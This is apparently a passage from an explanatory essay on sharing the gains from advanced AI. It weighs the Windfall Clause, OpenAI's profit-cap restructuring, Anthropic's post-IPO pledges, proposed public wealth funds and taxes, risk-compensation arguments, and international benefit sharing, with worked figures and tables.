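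A company might then decide that breaking the contract would cost less than paying. If it owes $247 billion, has a 30 per cent chance of being forced to pay and expects legal fees of $5 billion, refusing would cost it $79 billion on average. The law student's essay adds that a court may decline to order the company to keep its promise if money would be adequate compensation, or if the order would harm an innocent buyer of the AI.

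He suggests several fixes. A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could estimate the lost payments. The distributor could give the company something in return, because courts are less willing to enforce a pure gift. The company could also promise a special class of shares, which a court might order it to hand over because nobody could buy a substitute. He thinks a determined company with good lawyers could probably still escape the obligation.

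O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic about American law, under which courts have often enforced promises to charities. But they accept that a company with the most powerful AI might bribe or threaten officials, or be able to win every case. They suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. This access would help only while the company still obeyed judges, and people without bargaining power would have no other way to make the company pay.

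### Who would choose the causes

The clause could also give more power to the person who runs the winning company. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that managers would in practice choose where the donations went. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 per cent of a company and so receives 10 per cent of its profits. If the clause requires the company to donate half its profits, her own share falls to 5 per cent of the total, but she may direct the donated 50 per cent to causes she likes, including political ones.

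Letting the winner choose which causes receive the donations could make the race worse. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers dislike the donations equally. But a winner who chooses the causes may value the donations almost as much as money she keeps, while a rival with opposite politics may prefer that she had kept it. Each then has more reason to win.

An independent distributor would largely solve this, and all three of O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches send the money to a body outside the company. The essay's own remedy is for all the companies to name the same recipients in advance. Equal payments to every person would leave the least room for favouritism, though charities that prevent malaria, for example, may do more good per dollar.

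### Whether anyone has signed

It is unclear whether any AI company had signed a binding Windfall Clause by December 2026. In an undated comment, the essay's author knew of no company that had made such a promise and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. OpenAI formerly capped its investors' profits, a related commitment that did not depend on the company's share of world output.

The legal work also seems to have slowed. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* announced Bridge's study of the clause in several countries, but Bridge shelved it in 2023. A company could have signed privately, but it would have given up most of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile.

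## Other promises to share the gains

AI companies that have not signed the Windfall Clause can share their gains in other ways, and governments can require them to. By December 2026, some of these arrangements involved actual company shares and money, while others were only proposals.

| Form | What it transfers | Who can end it | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company charters and foundations | Income or shares, sometimes votes | Mainly the company's directors and owners | When the company sets it up, though payments may come years later |
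| Public wealth funds | Ownership, and votes if the law grants them | A later government, which could sell the shares | When the state acquires the shares |
| Taxes with cash payments | Income | The legislature, in any budget | Usually after profits arrive |
| Agreements between countries | Access to AI, chips or money | Mainly the supplying country | When governments agree |

### OpenAI's profit cap

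OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. The nonprofit would receive everything above the limits.

As with the Windfall Clause, the promise was easy to make while a windfall seemed unlikely, but it weakened as the prospect grew. Journalists reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a $1 billion limit would grow to $38 billion in 20 years.

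In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a social good as well as profit. It had a strong financial reason to do so. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the Japanese investor SoftBank had promised $30 billion but could have cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured.

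The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the stake at about $130 billion and wrote that the foundation would stay in control. The foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, at 27 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

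OpenAI could not simply cancel the cap, because the right to the excess profits belonged to a charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, reviewed the plan. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* describes months of scrutiny and concessions, and reports that OpenAI had abandoned an earlier plan to go fully for-profit.

Whether the foundation got a fair exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits would have let investors collect $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. The table leaves out the extra shares the foundation may receive.

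| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The foundation is better off without the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse off in the extreme case OpenAI designed the cap for. But investors would have had more reason to challenge the cap as profits grew, so a smaller claim that the foundation already owns may be more reliable.

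OpenAI's profit cap lasted six years and disappeared before the company had any large profits to share. This supports the worry that companies will abandon early promises once large profits are within reach. The public kept some claim to the gains because a separate body, the foundation, owned that claim and officials could defend it. But the foundation is not fully independent, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

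### Anthropic's pledges after its share sale

OpenAI's rival Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its employees and its seven founders had already promised to give away some of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the terms. The values below use the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November.

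| Promise | Value | Who can withdraw it | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of shares | $74 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges, plus shares that the company adds | $70 billion | Nobody, once the shares belong to a charity | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80% of the founders' own shares | $118 billion | Each founder | Up to a year after the sale, with no dates promised |

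These sums change with the share price. A rise of $10 a share adds about $8.5 billion to the fund alone.

The fund's stake in the company could also grow. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous step, a hundredfold increase would allow eleven additions, which would bring the stake to 27 per cent. This resembles the Windfall Clause's rising rates, except that the board can decline to add anything.

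Anthropic set up the fund as a limited-liability company that it owns outright. Pollard and Grantham-Philips explain in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) that such a company can pay individuals directly, which a charity often can't. But it has to disclose less, and the yearly spending rule for foundations doesn't apply to it. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told them the announcement was more a statement of intent to act later than an action now.

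The founders can give away most of their wealth and keep their power. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that each keeps a say in how to cast those votes with as little as 2 per cent of the shares he or she had at the sale. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board. Its members, who according to Anthropic include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, are a check on the founders, but the public does not elect them.

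Little of the promised money had been paid out by late November. Anthropic had pledged $50 million to a fund for charities around San Francisco, separately from the Public Benefit Fund, and the first $500,000 had gone to four local groups. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities were not counting on immediate donations. The OpenAI Foundation had promised $1 billion in 2026, less than 1 per cent of the value of its stake in OpenAI a year earlier.

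### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund would give citizens a claim on AI companies that doesn't depend on the founders' generosity. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 that would invest in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to an American fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A company worth $1.5 trillion would contribute shares worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American.

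President Trump has also spoken warmly of making the public a partner in AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). His administration had released no details of its talks with the companies by July, IANS reports in *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. His bill, U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with AI sales above $200 million a year. The president would appoint seven people, subject to Senate confirmation, to run the fund and vote its shares. They could not sell the shares, but the government could spend 5 per cent of the shares' average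 value each year on dividends and public services. Sanders estimates that each person would receive about $1,000 a year at first.

That estimate requires very valuable companies that pay large dividends. Paying $1,000 to each of 340 million people costs $340 billion. If this is 5 per cent of the fund, its shares must be worth $6.8 trillion and the companies must be worth $13.6 trillion in total. Because the fund can't sell its shares, the companies would have to pay it $340 billion in cash, and the same amount to their other shareholders. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. Anthropic's revenue, before costs, was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

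Companies or their shareholders might also argue in court that the bill violates the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Opponents worry about a government that both regulates companies and profits from them. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that the government might protect the companies it owns from competition. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that companies are offering shares partly as insurance against regulation. A fund that pays every voter a dividend would make this problem worse, because a safety rule that lowered profits would also lower voters' dividends.

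### A stake bought early or a tax begun late

A government could instead wait until AI companies have large profits and then tax them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support. He suggested taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. Trammell and Patel's tax on capital would work similarly.

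Suppose a country's AI companies are worth $5 trillion. Each year they earn 4 per cent of their value in profit and pay it all to shareholders. Their value grows by 20 per cent a year for ten years, and then by 5 per cent a year for another ten. One government borrows $500 billion at 4 per cent interest at the start to buy a 10 per cent stake in them. Another buys no shares and taxes profits at 10 per cent from year 11.

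| | 10% stake bought at the start | 10% tax from year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Income, years 1–10 | $0.62 trillion | none |
| Income, years 11–20 | $1.64 trillion | $1.64 trillion |
| Loan and interest | −$0.90 trillion | none |
| Value of the claim after year 20 | $5.04 trillion | $5.04 trillion if the tax is permanent, nothing if lawmakers repeal it |
| Total | $6.40 trillion | $6.68 trillion or $1.64 trillion |

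From year 11 the two governments receive the same income. The tax raises slightly more in total if it lasts for ever, because the government that taxes doesn't have to buy a stake. Buying early therefore has no financial advantage over a tax that is certain to pass and survive. If the realistic alternative to a permanent tax is no tax, the stake is better when the chance of getting the tax is below about 96 per cent.

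That chance may be much lower. By year 11 the owners would be six times richer than at the start and could spend far more to oppose the tax. A research group at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, adds in Yicai's *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (2026) that governments mostly expand welfare in good times and cut the broadest benefits first when money is short. The group expects income from assets that citizens own to be safer than payments funded by each year's taxes.

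The stake carries more financial risk. If the companies never grew, the dividends would only just cover the interest on the loan. If the companies lost 80 per cent of their value, the government would lose $400 billion, whereas it would have lost nothing by waiting. A state that received its shares free, as Altman and Sanders propose, would avoid this risk. In either case, a later government could sell the shares and spend the money.

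### What people are owed for bearing a risk

Many arguments for sharing are based on need, so they weaken once everyone has plenty. Bostrom and colleagues' fairness argument about the girl in Azerbaijan is based instead on the risk she bears. They propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people when someone else's activity exposes them to a chance of harm. They think this matters most when nobody could pay afterwards. If AI killed everyone, no victims would be left to compensate, so any payment has to come from the outcomes in which AI goes well.

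This claim doesn't weaken as the surplus grows, because the surplus doesn't reduce the risk she bore. Suppose a factory exposes a village to a one-in-ten chance of a fatal leak, and no leak happens. The villagers' claim is no weaker if the factory makes a fortune or the villagers themselves become rich.

It is less clear how much people are owed. One answer is enough to make the risk worth accepting. The table shows how far a person's consumption would have to rise for that, based on Jones's figures for an average American.

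| Risk of death | Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 20% | 4.5 times | no amount is enough |

On this reading, a vast surplus makes the debt easier to pay, because doubling everyone's consumption would take only a small part of an economy a hundred times larger. But Bostrom and colleagues write that the girl should get a "commensurate portion of the benefits". If that means a portion in line with her part of the risk, and everyone bears the same risk, each person might be owed an equal share of the surplus. In a world economy a hundred times larger than in 2025, that would be about $1.4 million per person a year. The first reading supports a generous minimum, but on the second, how the surplus is divided matters however large it becomes.

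Developers could reply that the girl will also gain from new medicines and cheaper goods without a special payment. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that if developers had to pay for the risks they create but got no credit for the benefits to others, they might give up experiments that are good for society. Where no payment would be enough, as in the last row at γ = 2, the argument is stronger for reducing the risk than for sharing the proceeds.

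### Sharing between countries

An American tax or wealth fund would probably pay only Americans. A country without AI companies has none of its own to tax or buy, although its people may have supplied data for training AI. The Pangoal group therefore thinks such countries need a say in how the gains cross borders.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that countries or companies could share.

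- **Resources for building AI**, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.
- **Access to finished AI**, through applications, through connections to models on the developer's computers, or through open models that anyone can download.
- **Money**, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

Some supporters mainly want to reduce poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current pace that number will fall by only 16 per cent by 2030. Others want poorer countries to have some influence over the technology they will depend on. Leading countries may also share for strategic reasons, such as to win allies, gain customers or persuade other states to accept safety rules. Such strategic motives give them a reason to keep their promises, but only while they need something from the recipients.

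Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing would be unnecessary, since popular AI models are already available in most countries and companies want customers everywhere. But people need computers and reliable internet to use the models, and both are less common in poorer countries.

The most serious objection is that sharing could spread dangerous abilities or intensify the race between developers. A supplier can limit this risk by keeping a model on its own computers and watching how people use it. But then it can also cut off access, or threaten to, to win concessions on trade or foreign policy. Handing over the model itself gives the recipient the most secure access, but it is often the least safe option for everyone else, because the supplier can't take the model back and the recipient can remove the safeguards.

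Giving chips leaves the recipient partly dependent too. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, as Albrecht estimates, a gift of chips is worth 17 per cent as much after five years. The recipient then needs new ones from the same few suppliers. Giving money carries less security risk, but the donor can stop sending it.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for development, while governments discuss larger schemes. They suggest the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one possible forum. UN members agreed in August 2025 on how it would work and scheduled its first meeting for July 2026, but they gave it no money to distribute. The United States began a programme in 2025 to promote exports of American chips and models, which widens access through sales.

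*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., December 2025) found no systematic arrangement for spreading AI's benefits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes one harder to create. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that this rivalry strongly influences how the benefits spread.

### Which form answers which worry

Taxes that fund cash payments are the most direct answer to poverty within a country, because a government can set the amount according to need without waiting for dividends or donors. Charity can reach people abroad, but even very large pledges are small compared with the need. Anthropic's pledges totaled about $262 billion at the November price, which would give the world's 700 million poorest people a one-time payment of about $370 each.

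None of the four forms changes people's rank much unless it transfers a very large share. Suppose that, in the imagined country where one household takes 90 per cent of income, a public fund or a tax collected a tenth of that household's income and divided it equally. Ordinary incomes would rise from $500,000 to $950,000, but the richest household would still have 81 per cent of the total. If the state collected half, as a 50 per cent stake would, ordinary incomes would reach $2.75 million and the richest household would keep 45 per cent of the total, still far more than any other household.

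Addressing worries about control requires votes, which cash payments and most donations don't provide. Sanders's fund would have votes, but a president would choose the people who cast them, so control could pass from a few founders to a few officials. Electing the fund's board, or giving citizens their own voting shares, would spread control more widely. The Pangoal group describes successful entrepreneurs continuing to make decisions while most of the income goes to the public, which could end poverty without spreading control.

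To make a promise hard to revoke, a company or government has to give up the asset. The OpenAI Foundation's shares are safer in this respect than the Anthropic founders' pledges. A public fund is safer if selling its assets requires more than an ordinary vote, as spending Alaska's protected savings does.
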